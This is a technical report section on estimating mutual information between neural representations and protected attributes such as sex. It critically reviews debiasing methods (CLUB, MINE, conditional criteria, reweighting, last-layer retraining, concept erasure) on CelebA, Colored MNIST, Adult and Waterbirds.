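Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) argue in *FairEnc* that estimators like MINE suit tasks that maximise information but not tasks that minimise it, because training to minimise a lower bound may only make the bound looser. An upper bound would be better in principle, because lowering it forces the true value down too.

CLUB is an estimator designed to give such a bound. It trains a predictor q of the attribute and calculates

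E_true[ln q(a|z)] − E_shuffled[ln q(a|z)].

CLUB is an upper bound if the predictor q gives the true probabilities. For the on/off representation that was on for 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men, it comes to −0.50 + 0.92 = 0.42 nats, compared with a true value of 0.19. But if q always gives 50%, both terms are −0.69 and the estimate is zero, which is below the true value. CLUB therefore depends on a good predictor, as the lower bounds do, and a network whose representation misleads the predictor can make either kind of estimate too low.

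Elhabebe and colleagues compared CLUB with their own method while training a model to detect glaucoma from images of the retina. Their method learns a dictionary of 64 typical feature vectors, describes each image by weights that measure how close it is to each vector, and calculates mutual information from those weights. The gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, averaged over race, gender, ethnicity and language, was 5.1 points with the dictionary and 8.2 with CLUB.

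That is weak evidence for the dictionary method. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the CLUB runs had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so the difference is only a little more than one standard error. The experiment is also weak evidence about upper and lower bounds in general, since it didn't include MINE or measure the information left in the features. The dictionary method itself gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error, because it computes the weights from the features, and by the data processing inequality the weights can't contain more information about the attribute than the features do. So if its advantage over CLUB is real, the direction of the bound doesn't explain it.

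### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

The first check is to shuffle the attribute labels among the examples, train a new critic and score it on held-out data. Shuffling makes the true mutual information zero, so the estimate should be close to zero. Repeating this 20 times shows how much the estimate varies by chance. If the true mutual information with the real labels were also zero, their estimate would be higher than all 20 shuffled estimates about 5% of the time.

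Some estimators fail when the true value is zero. In Foresti and colleagues' test on 16 CIFAR-10 features, one version of MINDE was off by 4.06 nats, although the most that ten classes allow is 2.3. Song and Ermon ran a similar check on images. They also required that processing the data not raise the estimate, and that adding a second independent copy of the data double it. None of the estimators they tested passed all three checks, but those that train a critic did badly mainly when the mutual information was high, while the generative ones struggled when it was low. This favours critics for a binary attribute, since mutual information with a binary attribute is always low. *MIST* (2025) applies versions of the same checks to a newer estimator, using images of handwritten digits with some rows hidden.

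The next check is to add the attribute itself to the representation as one more feature. The estimate should rise to nearly H(A), or 0.69 nats for an evenly split binary attribute. If it doesn't, the critic has failed to use this feature, perhaps because the other features have much larger values or because training stopped too early. An estimate clearly above H(A) is also wrong, regardless of the critic used.

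The third check is to plant a trace of known size. Shuffle the attribute labels again, so that the representation holds no information about them, and add a copy of the shuffled labels with some of the values flipped at random. For an evenly split binary attribute, the true mutual information is then:

| Share of copied labels that are correct | I(Z;A), nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
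| 70% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.02 |

The smallest trace that the critic reliably recovers is its detection limit. If it finds the 70% copy but not the 60% one, a debiased network with an estimate of zero could still leak 0.02 nats. A copy in a separate feature is easy to find, so it is worth testing a hidden copy too, for example by encoding it in the signs of two features or by passing the whole representation through a fixed random network. If the critic recovers the plain copy but misses the hidden one, its estimate can't support a claim that debiasing removed the attribute.

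The final check is whether the estimate rises with a stronger critic and more data. This involves doubling the critic's width, adding a layer, trying a different type of estimator, and comparing the results from a quarter, a half and all of the examples. If the held-out estimate keeps rising, the earlier values were too low and the latest one may be too. A stronger critic can also memorise more, so each new critic needs its own run with shuffled labels.

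## Choosing the data on which mutual information is measured

An estimate of I(Z;A) depends on the examples as well as on the network. Suppose a network recognises blond hair perfectly and records nothing else, so its Z is a single on/off value. On CelebA's balanced test set, half of the blond people are men, so Z doesn't help predict a person's sex, and I(Z;A) is 0. On the full training set, where most blond people are women, I(Z;A) for the same network is 0.06 nats. Removing the blond men and the non-blond women from that training set raises it to 0.57 nats, the maximum for the remaining photographs, because hair colour then determines sex in them.

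*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows the same effect with the accuracy of a probe trained to predict a concept from a representation built without that concept's feature. When the concept was uncorrelated with the main task's label in the data, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as it should be. As the correlation grew stronger, the probe's accuracy rose, because the representation still contained the label's features and the probe could use those instead.

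### A bound on performance and a floor on information

Li and colleagues proved an inequality that ties this effect to the bias strength H(Y|A):

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The proof needs only the chain rule, which splits the information that Z holds about the label and the attribute together. The split works in either order:

I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;A|Y) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A).

Here I(Z;A|Y) is the conditional mutual information, the information Z contains about A among examples with the same label. It is never negative, so dropping it gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A). The last term, I(Z;Y|A), can't exceed H(Y|A), because Z can't remove more uncertainty about the label than remains once the attribute is known. Substituting H(Y|A) for I(Z;Y|A) gives the bound.

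Li and colleagues use the bound as an upper limit on performance. The last layer's output can't contain more information about the label than Z does, so the classifier can't do well if Z holds little information about the attribute and the bias is strong. In the extreme case where H(Y|A) and I(Z;A) are both 0, I(Z;Y) is also 0, and no classifier that uses Z can do better than guessing.

The same inequality also gives a floor:

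I(Z;A) ≥ I(Z;Y) − H(Y|A).

If Z determines the label, I(Z;Y) equals H(Y), and the right-hand side becomes H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is I(Y;A). So every representation that determines the label has mutual information of at least I(Y;A) with the attribute, whether or not the network uses the attribute. For the hair-only network, the mutual information is exactly I(Y;A).

Suppose that label and attribute are both binary and evenly split, and that the two kinds of conflicting example are equally common. These are the values of I(Z;A), in nats, for a network whose Z contains only the label and for one whose Z contains only the attribute:

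| Conflicting share of the data | H(Y\|A) | Z contains only the label | Z contains only the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The two networks' mutual information with the protected attribute always differs by H(Y|A). With 0.5% conflicting examples, the gap between a network that ignores sex and one that records only sex is only 0.03 nats, which is smaller than MINE's error in Foresti and colleagues' test on 512 features. The gap is still small with ten classes. If 99.5% of the images in Colored MNIST are aligned and the other colours are equally common among the rest, a network that records only the digit has 2.26 of a possible 2.30 nats of information about colour.

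### Colored MNIST with very little colour variation

Li and colleagues tested how well existing methods work as the bias approaches this extreme. They used the *Learning Not to Learn* version of Colored MNIST, where a smaller colour variance means a stronger bias. Earlier papers had reported results for variances between 0.02 and 0.05. Li and colleagues extended the range down to 0, where colour determines the digit. At each variance, they trained a small convolutional network 15 times on 50,000 digits and tested it on 10,000 digits with random colours.

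Above 0.02 every method clearly beat the baseline. Below that, the advantage shrank quickly, and at zero variance all of them were close to chance. Li and colleagues call the weakest bias at which a method no longer beats the baseline its breaking point, and give these values:

| Method | What it does | Breaking point (colour variance) |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | Separates target features from attribute features across images | 0.002 |
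| BackMI | Uses MINE as a training penalty (Ragonesi and colleagues' method) | 0.007 |
| LNL | Trains against a bias predictor (*Learning Not to Learn*) | 0.009 |
| EnD | Pushes the feature vectors of same-coloured images towards right angles | 0.012 |

A lower breaking point is better because it means the method still helps under stronger bias. LNL and EnD perform about equally well at moderate variances, so the usual comparisons would not have shown the difference between them.

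Li and colleagues found the breaking points with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of results. Their null hypothesis was that the method is better than the baseline, and the breaking point is the largest variance at which they could reject it at the 5% level. This is an odd choice of null hypothesis, because failing to reject it doesn't establish that the method is better. LNL's p-value just above its breaking point is 0.436, which is consistent with an advantage but isn't evidence of one. If they had required evidence of an advantage, the breaking points would probably have been at higher variances.

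With 15 runs on each side, this test can produce only 16 different p-values, and just one of them, 0.038, lies between 0.02 and 0.09. The published table contains a dozen others in that range, so the test must have used something other than two sets of 15 accuracies. The breaking points are therefore best treated as approximate, though the decline in accuracy doesn't depend on them.

### CelebA and Adult with no conflicting examples

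For CelebA, Li and colleagues removed every conflicting photograph from the training set. According to the counts in *ExMap*, this leaves 89,754 photographs, of which 22,880 are of blond women and 66,874 are of non-blond men. For Adult, they replaced the conflicting records with the same number of aligned ones, which kept the training set at 7,076 records. H(Y|A) is 0 in both training sets.

They then trained a baseline and six debiasing methods, five times each on CelebA and 25 times on Adult. Two of the methods are new here. DI (domain independent training) learns one shared representation with a separate classifier for each attribute value, and BCL is a contrastive method. The accuracies come from the balanced test sets and their conflicting halves, and I(Z;A) is a MINE estimate on the training set:

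| Method | CelebA unbiased | CelebA conflicting | CelebA I(Z;A) | Adult unbiased | Adult conflicting | Adult I(Z;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.11 | 33.89 | 0.57 | 50.59 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| LNL | 64.81 | 29.72 | 0.56 | 50.10 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| DI | 66.83 | 33.94 | 0.55 | 50.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LfF | 64.43 | 30.45 | 0.57 | 50.33 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| EnD | 66.53 | 31.34 | 0.57 | 50.59 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
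| CSAD | 63.24 | 29.13 | 0.55 | 50.76 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| BCL | 65.30 | 33.44 | 0.56 | 50.83 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

No method meaningfully beats the baseline on conflicting examples, and all of them score far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The Adult baseline's aligned accuracy works out to 99.99%, almost 99 points above its conflicting accuracy, so in effect it predicts income from sex alone.

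Li and colleagues interpret the mutual information columns as further evidence that the methods failed. They argue that none of the methods could remove the information about sex, because at this bias strength removing it would also have destroyed the ability to predict the label. They conclude that existing methods work only when the bias is fairly weak, and warn against using them on small datasets, where strong correlations can easily arise.

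### Why the training-set estimate can't reveal reliance

Each baseline value equals H(A), the maximum, for its training set. On the CelebA training set, the hair-only network would have the same I(Z;A) as the baseline, 0.57 nats, because every blond person there is a woman and everybody else is a man, so the network's on/off value identifies everyone's sex. But the hair-only network would get all of the conflicting test photographs right, whereas the baseline gets a third of them right.

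When each label occurs with exactly one attribute value, Y and A carry the same information, so I(Z;A) = I(Z;Y) for every possible Z. A method can then lower I(Z;A) only by learning less about the training labels. An estimate of 0.57 nats means that the network has learned its training labels, which it could have done by using hair, using faces or memorising the photographs.

This also undermines the trade-off that Li and colleagues see in the CelebA results, where the methods that reduced I(Z;A), apart from DI, lost accuracy. The reductions are 0.01 or 0.02 nats, while the standard deviations are as large as 0.07, and LfF lost 1.7 points of unbiased accuracy with no measured reduction. The original tables also list 0.57 and 0.69 nats for random guessing. A random guess contains no information about sex, so those entries make sense only as the maximum possible mutual information.

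Li and colleagues built 16 more training sets for CelebA and 11 for Adult, with bias levels between those of the extreme and original data. They describe three phases as the bias weakens. At first the methods don't reduce I(Z;A), which they attribute to the greater weight of accuracy in the training objectives. Around the breaking point, I(Z;A) starts to fall. Past that point, it drops further below the baseline's while accuracy approaches its best value.

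Part of this pattern would appear even if the methods worked equally well throughout, because each training set has its own floor. For a network that recognises hair perfectly, the floor falls from 0.57 nats at the extreme to 0.06 on the original CelebA training set, while the maximum rises from 0.57 to 0.68. Near the extreme, the floor and maximum are so close that a successful method and a failed one would have similar scores. Comparisons with the baseline on the same training set become informative only as the gap widens.

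### What the bound does and doesn't rule out

The bound itself is sound. Li and colleagues also checked it with MINE estimates on CelebA and found that it held for every method, although a violation would only have shown that the estimates were wrong.

However, all terms in the bound have to come from the same distribution. On balanced data with two equally common labels, H(Y|A) is 0.69 nats, so the bound becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + 0.69. Every network satisfies this, since I(Z;Y) can't exceed 0.69. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a network that holds no information about sex on balanced data and still recognises hair perfectly, even if its training set had no conflicting examples.

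Even the result that no classifier can beat guessing applies only to the data on which I(Z;A) is zero. Suppose that Z is always on for blond men, always off for non-blond women and decided by a coin toss for everyone else. On the CelebA training set without conflicting photographs, Z is always a coin toss, so it carries no information about sex or hair colour. On the balanced test set, predicting blond whenever Z is on gives the right hair colour 75% of the time.

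The obstacle is that the training data can't show which of the two rules is wanted. If every blond person is a woman, "blond" and "woman" fit the labels equally well. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) assume that every attribute value occurs, however rarely, with every label. They write that without this, debiasing from observational data alone is generally impossible, whatever the method. A network may still learn the intended rule if that rule is easier, as Nam and colleagues' colour-naming network did when digit and colour were 99% correlated. The CelebA baseline evidently learned something about hair too, since it got some of the conflicting photographs right.

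The accuracies therefore still support Li and colleagues' practical conclusion that the methods they tested stop helping as the conflicting examples run out. The estimates of I(Z;A) at the extreme add no support, because they would have been the same if debiasing had succeeded.

### Balancing the data by reweighting

The obvious remedy is to measure I(Z;A) on data where the attribute is unrelated to the label. If the available data contain every combination, weighting the examples can achieve this without discarding any. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give each example the weight

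p(y) / p(y|a),

which makes a combination count for more if it is rarer than it would be without the correlation. In CelebA's training set 14.9% of the people are blond but only 2.0% of the men are, so each blond man gets a weight of about 7.3 and each blond woman a weight of about 0.6. The averages in MINE's formula or in a probe's cross-entropy then become weighted averages. On the reweighted data I(Y;A) is 0, and so is the floor.

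The weights magnify sampling error, since 1,387 blond men represent more than 10,000. They also can't correct for a combination that is missing from the dataset, because there are no examples to weight.

Even on balanced data, I(Z;A) can miss information that mixes the attribute with the label. Suppose Z records only whether a person is bias-conflicting. On the balanced test set, half the women and half the men are bias-conflicting, so I(Z;A) is 0. But anyone who also knows the person's hair colour can work out their sex, because a bias-conflicting blond person is a man. Puli and colleagues show that such mixed features can hurt performance, because their relationship with the label changes when the correlation between label and attribute changes. They therefore require the attribute to be independent of the representation and the label taken together, so that I(Z,Y;A) is 0 on the balanced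 distribution.

They tried this as a training penalty on red and green digits. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in training, and this relationship was reversed in the test. The digit matched the label only 75% of the time, so 75% was the best score a classifier could get without using colour. Ordinary training scored 10% on the test, and training with the penalty on reweighted data scored 75%.

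### Conditioning on the label

A different remedy is to keep the correlated data but compare only people with the same hair colour, which is what I(Z;A|Y) does.

Seo and colleagues justify it with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a cause of the second. In this report's letters, information about the attribute can reach the representation in two ways:

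- A → X → Z. A person's sex affects the photograph, and the photograph affects the representation.
- A ← C → Y → X → Z. Some background context C makes sex and hair colour go together in the collection. Hair colour affects the photograph, and the photograph affects the representation.

The route through C is called a backdoor path. It exists in any network that has learned to recognise hair, so I(Z;A) is above zero even if the network extracts nothing else about sex. Holding hair colour fixed blocks this path and leaves the direct one.

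The hair-only network now scores 0 on any data, since its Z never varies among people with the same hair colour. For a network whose Z contains only the attribute, I(Z;A|Y) equals H(A|Y), which is the same as H(Y|A) in the evenly split population above. Its score is therefore 0.50 nats with 20% conflicting examples, 0.20 with 5% and 0.03 with 0.5%. Conditioning makes results much easier to read because an ideal network scores zero, but it doesn't widen the difference between the two networks, so the estimate must be as precise as before.

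To calculate the measure, Seo and colleagues rearrange the chain rule:

I(Z;A|Y) = I(Z;Y,A) − I(Z;Y).

They estimate the two terms on the right with separate MINE critics and subtract. Each estimate is a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound. If the estimate of I(Z;Y,A) is 0.10 nats too low and the estimate of I(Z;Y) is 0.02 nats too low, the difference is 0.08 nats too low and could be negative for a well-debiased network.

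In training they avoid the subtraction. The chain rule also gives

I(Z,Y;A) = I(Y;A) + I(Z;A|Y),

and I(Y;A) depends only on the data, so reducing I(Z,Y;A) reduces I(Z;A|Y) by the same amount. One critic is enough. The same rearrangement would suit measurement, because I(Y;A) can come from a table of counts, and subtracting it from a single lower bound leaves a lower bound. A probe that receives both Z and the true label works too: H(A|Y) minus its cross-entropy on held-out examples is a lower bound on I(Z;A|Y). On balanced data I(Y;A) is 0, so I(Z;A|Y) equals the quantity that Puli and colleagues penalise.

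Seo and colleagues measure I(Z;A|Y) on the test splits of their datasets, which avoids confusing what a network has learned with what it has memorised. The maximum possible value of I(Z;A|Y), which is H(A|Y), is 0.63 nats on CelebA's test split.

### Evidence for conditioning, and where it fails

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, had proposed the same criterion for training. They consider biases that arise during data collection and are absent when the classifier is in use. One of their examples is a system that warns drivers of aquaplaning. Photographing aquaplaning on public roads is dangerous, so those photographs come from a special facility, and a classifier can identify them by their background.

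Reimers and colleagues prove, for the linear case, that the best possible classifier under this kind of bias satisfies conditional independence but not ordinary independence. A perfect classifier's output is the label, so among examples with the same label it is constant and can't depend on the attribute. Across the whole training set, though, the output correlates with the attribute exactly as the label does. A penalty on unconditional dependence therefore penalizes correct predictions. The argument doesn't cover cases where the attribute also affects the outcome in real use. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where sex affects the outcome through pregnancy.

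They tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, training a ResNet-18 on sets with different proportions of dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats. The penalties used HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that doesn't require estimating mutual information. Some of the accuracies on a balanced test set were:

| Dogs with dark fur, and cats with light fur | Baseline | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
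|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

The conditional penalty beat the unconditional one on every biased set, and the difference tended to grow with the bias. But it never improved on using no penalty by as much as 2 points. By comparison, the baseline scored 17 points higher when 10% of the photographs were bias-conflicting than when none were.

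At 0% and 100%, fur colour and species coincide, and the conditional penalty had almost no effect. This is because H(A|Y) is 0 when the label determines the attribute, so I(Z;A|Y) is 0 for every network, including one that uses only fur colour. On the CelebA training set without conflicting photographs, every network, including Li and colleagues' baseline, would therefore get a perfect conditional score of zero. The unconditional measure would give the worst possible score there to every network that has learned its labels.

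One of Reimers and colleagues' own experiments seems to contradict this. They trained on small images of green crosses and violet squares, with no exceptions, and mixed the colours and shapes in the test. When the task was to recognise shape, the three versions of their method scored between 84.0% and 85.4%, against 81.9% for the baseline, a difference within about two standard errors. When the task was to recognise colour, they scored about 87% against 79%, a clear gain.

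This is probably because the attribute they penalised was a continuous measurement of pixel values, which can vary a little among images of the same class. They also chose their method's settings using a balanced validation set, which supplies some of the information missing from the training data.

Kavak and colleagues apply the conditional criterion to the predictions, requiring Ŷ to be independent of A given Y. Under their causal assumptions, this guarantees that the known biases can affect the predictions only through the label's effect on the input. They point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer also passes. The criterion covers only recorded attributes, so an unrecorded one can still bias the result.

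### Adding data from outside

If a training set can't distinguish sex from hair colour, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei et al., 2023) proves that no method can remove an extreme bias and keep its accuracy unless there is another distribution, with the same overall mix of inputs, labels and attributes, in which H(Y|A) is above zero. In this example, that means sex doesn't fully determine hair colour. A sample from this distribution needs labels only for the attribute, not for hair colour or any other target.

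Their method uses such a sample to train a filter that takes in a photograph and returns one with the sex removed:

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a MINE penalty pushes these numbers to be independent of sex.
2. A decoder rebuilds the photograph from the numbers and the person's sex. Given a neutral value in place of the sex, it produces the filtered photograph.
3. A separate network checks that the rebuilt photograph shows the right sex and that the filtered one shows the neutral value.
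4. Two further losses keep the rebuilt photograph close to the original and make the filtered one look realistic.

They then pass the biased training set through the frozen filter and train an ordinary classifier on the result. For CelebA, the outside data were either synthetic faces or FFHQ, another collection of faces. For Adult, they were the balanced training records without the income labels. This choice is generous because it includes the records that the experimenters had removed to create the bias.

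| Training without conflicting examples | Unbiased | Conflicting | I(Z;A), training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, baseline | 66.11 | 33.89 | 0.57 |
| CelebA, filter without outside data | 66.31 | 32.22 | 0.55 |
| CelebA, filter with FFHQ | 71.53 | 47.17 | 0.47 |
| CelebA, filter with synthetic faces | 71.37 | 48.06 | 0.45 |
| Adult, baseline | 50.59 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| Adult, filter without outside data | 50.09 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
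| Adult, filter with outside data | 74.93 | 57.63 | 0.45 |

The filter helped only when outside data was used, raising bias-conflicting accuracy by about 14 percentage points on CelebA and 56 on Adult. Reliance on sex remained considerable, since bias-conflicting accuracy on CelebA was still below 50% and bias-aligned accuracy works out at about 95%.

The fall in I(Z;A) is harder to interpret. On these training sets I(Z;A) equals I(Z;Y), so a perfect filter followed by a perfect hair classifier would have scored 0.57 nats, the same as the baseline. The lower estimates mean that the new networks captured less information about their training labels, perhaps because the filter had removed the feature that was easiest to learn.

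A separate experiment gives a better idea of how much information about sex the filter leaves in the photographs. Li and colleagues trained a filter on the full CelebA training set, then trained a network to predict sex from the filtered photographs. On the balanced test set, where hair colour does not help predict sex, the network was right 84.74% of the time, compared with 98.25% without the filter. The filtered photographs therefore still contain at least 0.27 nats of information about sex.

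Much of the improvement seems to come from the outside data themselves. In another test, a classifier trained on the biased photographs added hair labels to FFHQ, some of them wrong, and every method was then trained on the enlarged set. DI's conflicting accuracy rose from 33.94% to 46.89%, close to the filter's 47.17%, and combining the filter with the new labels gave 48.72%. The outside data must also be reasonably free of the bias. On Colored MNIST, the filter lost its advantage over the baseline when colour predicted the digit too well in the outside sample.

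### What each choice can detect

The table gives the values, in nats, for an evenly split population. "Hair only" and "sex only" refer to networks whose Z contains only that attribute.

| Data | Measure | Hair only | Sex only | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflicting examples | I(Z;A) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Whether Z holds the training label |
| No conflicting examples | I(Z;A\|Y) | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
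| 5% conflicting | I(Z;A) | 0.49 | 0.69 | Information about sex above the floor of 0.49, provided that Z determines hair colour |
| 5% conflicting | I(Z;A\|Y) | 0 | 0.20 | Information about sex beyond what hair colour gives away, on a compressed scale |
| Balanced, by selection or weighting | I(Z;A) | 0 | 0.69 | Information about sex that Z gives by itself |
| Balanced, by selection or weighting | I(Z;A\|Y) | 0 | 0.69 | The same, plus information that emerges only when hair colour is known |

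## When accuracy and mutual information disagree

Suppose a Colored MNIST network's representation Z has two separate parts, one recording the digit's shape and the other its colour, both without error. The last layer gives the colour part a weight of zero, so the prediction doesn't depend on colour, and the network classifies every bias-conflicting image correctly. But Z still contains the exact colour. If ten colours are equally common, I(Z;A) is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest value possible.

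If we now replace the last layer with one that uses only the colour part of Z and predicts the digit that usually has that colour, bias-conflicting accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, while I(Z;A) stays at 2.30 nats because Z hasn't changed. I(Z;A) depends only on Z and the attribute, so it doesn't measure how the last layer weights Z.

### The four combinations

On balanced data, high mutual information is compatible with any accuracy, but low mutual information limits how much the predictions can depend on the attribute. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves that the covariance between two bounded quantities can't exceed a limit set by their mutual information. Combined with the data processing inequality, this gives, for two equally common labels and two equally common attribute values,

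|aligned accuracy − bias-conflicting accuracy| ≤ √(2 I(Z;A)).

The exact limits are slightly tighter than the formula when the mutual information is high:

| I(Z;A), nats | Largest possible gap, points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.19 | 60 |
| 0.69 | 100 |

If I(Z;A) is zero, the predictions are independent of the attribute on that distribution, whatever the last layer does. A small value guarantees much less. At 0.02 nats, which is 3% of the maximum, the gap can still be 20 points. These limits apply to the true mutual information, which MINE and probes can underestimate.

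The table also gives a way to check an estimate of mutual information. Li and colleagues' CelebA baseline had a gap of 64 points on the balanced test set, so the mutual information on that set must be at least 0.23 nats. A lower estimate on the same photographs would be wrong, unless sampling error explained the difference.

| Bias-conflicting accuracy | I(Z;A) on balanced data | What one can conclude |
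|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The network recognises the class, and this critic can't recover much about the attribute |
| High | High | Z contains the attribute, but the last layer gets most conflicting examples right anyway |
| Low | High | The network relies on the attribute if its aligned accuracy is much higher; otherwise it may just be bad at the task |
| Low | Low | The network is bad at the task, or the estimate of I(Z;A) is too low |

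High bias-conflicting accuracy indicates successful debiasing only if aligned accuracy is also high, since an overcorrected network can score well on conflicting examples too. When bias-conflicting accuracy is low and I(Z;A) is high, the evidence that the network relies on the protected attribute is the gap between aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy. The high I(Z;A) adds little, because a network that doesn't use the attribute to make predictions can have the same I(Z;A).

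### Two rankings on CelebA

Seo and colleagues ran a version of the last-layer swap on a real network. They trained a baseline to recognise hair colour in CelebA, froze its features, and retrained the last layer on data resampled to reduce the imbalance between blond and non-blond people. Unbiased accuracy rose by 8 points and worst-group accuracy by 19. Because the features were frozen, any measure of what they contain would be unchanged. Seo and colleagues conclude that accuracy can miss bias in the features.

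The experiment shows less clearly whether the classifier came to rely less on sex. Resampling by hair colour makes a classifier more likely to label anyone blond. That would raise accuracy on blond men, usually the group with the lowest accuracy, even if the last layer kept the same weight on sex.

They then measured I(Z;A|Y) in networks trained with their own penalty on that quantity and with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

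| Training method | I(Z;A\|Y), nats | Unbiased accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.435 | 84.1 | 53.2 |
| Penalty | 0.111 | 88.1 | 67.4 |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 89.4 | 77.6 |
| Group DRO with penalty | 0.045 | 90.7 | 85.4 |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 10 points higher than the penalty's, but it left almost all of the information about sex in place. On Waterbirds, the two methods had nearly equal worst-group accuracy (72.4% for Group DRO and 72.2% for the penalty), but I(Z;A|Y) was 0.376 nats for Group DRO and 0.107 nats for the penalty.

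Reducing mutual information further doesn't always improve accuracy either. When Seo and colleagues doubled the weight of the penalty on CelebA, I(Z;A|Y) fell from 0.111 to 0.046 nats, but worst-group accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 65.6%. In a network that recognised smiles, the penalty cut the information from 0.126 to 0.011 nats but raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points. The baseline's worst-group accuracy was already 88.6%, so there was little reliance on the protected attribute to remove.

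These are single figures without error bars. With 180 blond men in the test set, the sampling margin on the 10-point difference is about 9 points if we treat the results as independent. The change from 0.435 to 0.409 nats is too small to interpret, since each value is the difference between two MINE estimates. The fall to 0.111 is much larger, but the penalty trains the network to lower this quantity, so we should check the result with a critic of a different design.

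Seo and colleagues suggest that Group DRO may work by changing the last layer's weights on features related to sex, without debiasing the features. They didn't test this by exchanging last layers between networks, but other work on last layers supports it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) turned the last-layer swap into a debiasing method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set in which all groups are equally common. To use more of the data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. They also penalise large weights in a way that lets the new layer drop features altogether.

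On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, close to Group DRO's 88.9%, but lowered average accuracy by 4 points. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO.

The method works because the biased network has already learned the features that define the class. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which every bird was on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test images, but 94% when they put the birds on a plain grey background. Low bias-conflicting accuracy therefore doesn't mean that Z lacks information about the class-defining features.

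In another experiment, however, each image had an easy digit in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half, and both correlated with the label. When the picture was a car or a truck and the correlation was perfect, a new last layer could not recover it well. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a later study by Izmailov and others, which found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from Group DRO. This fits the suggestion that much of Group DRO's benefit comes from the last layer.

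Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining sometimes helps even when the retraining data aren't balanced. They first suspected that the original features bunch too tightly around the average of each class, but measurements during training didn't support this.

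The explanation was group balance. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training set and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original set. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained network had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a network trained from the start at the same ratio.

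This matters for anyone who shares features with other teams. A last layer fitted to balanced data can work well on features that encode sex, but another team may fit its own last layer to data in which sex predicts the label. The resulting classifier can then rely on sex again, even though the features haven't changed.

### Recovering an attribute after its removal

Removing the attribute from the features would prevent this, but it is hard to do. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that race, gender and age could still be recovered from features after adversarial training. The adversaries' accuracy was around 50% in every case, but when the main task was predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, new classifiers predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy for race from 56.0% to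 54.8%, but nothing they tried prevented leakage completely.

Since then, research on concept erasure has developed ways to edit a frozen representation so that an attribute is no longer recoverable. Linear methods such as LEACE provably prevent any linear probe from beating guessing, although nonlinear probes often still can. Nonlinear methods go further, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduced probes to nearly random accuracy in some settings. The attribute became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation.

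In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to remove only the protected attribute from a representation. An encoder compresses the original representation, and a decoder reconstructs it from the compressed version and the person's attribute. They penalize dependence between the compressed version and the attribute. The compressed version doesn't need to contain the attribute, because the decoder receives it separately.

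They tested this on biographies, erasing gender from representations made by the language model BERT and then predicting each person's profession. Gender probes were about 56% accurate after erasure, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. The strongest earlier method reached about 61% profession accuracy at the same level of erasure. On representations from LLaMA, another language model, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender probes were still about 63% accurate.

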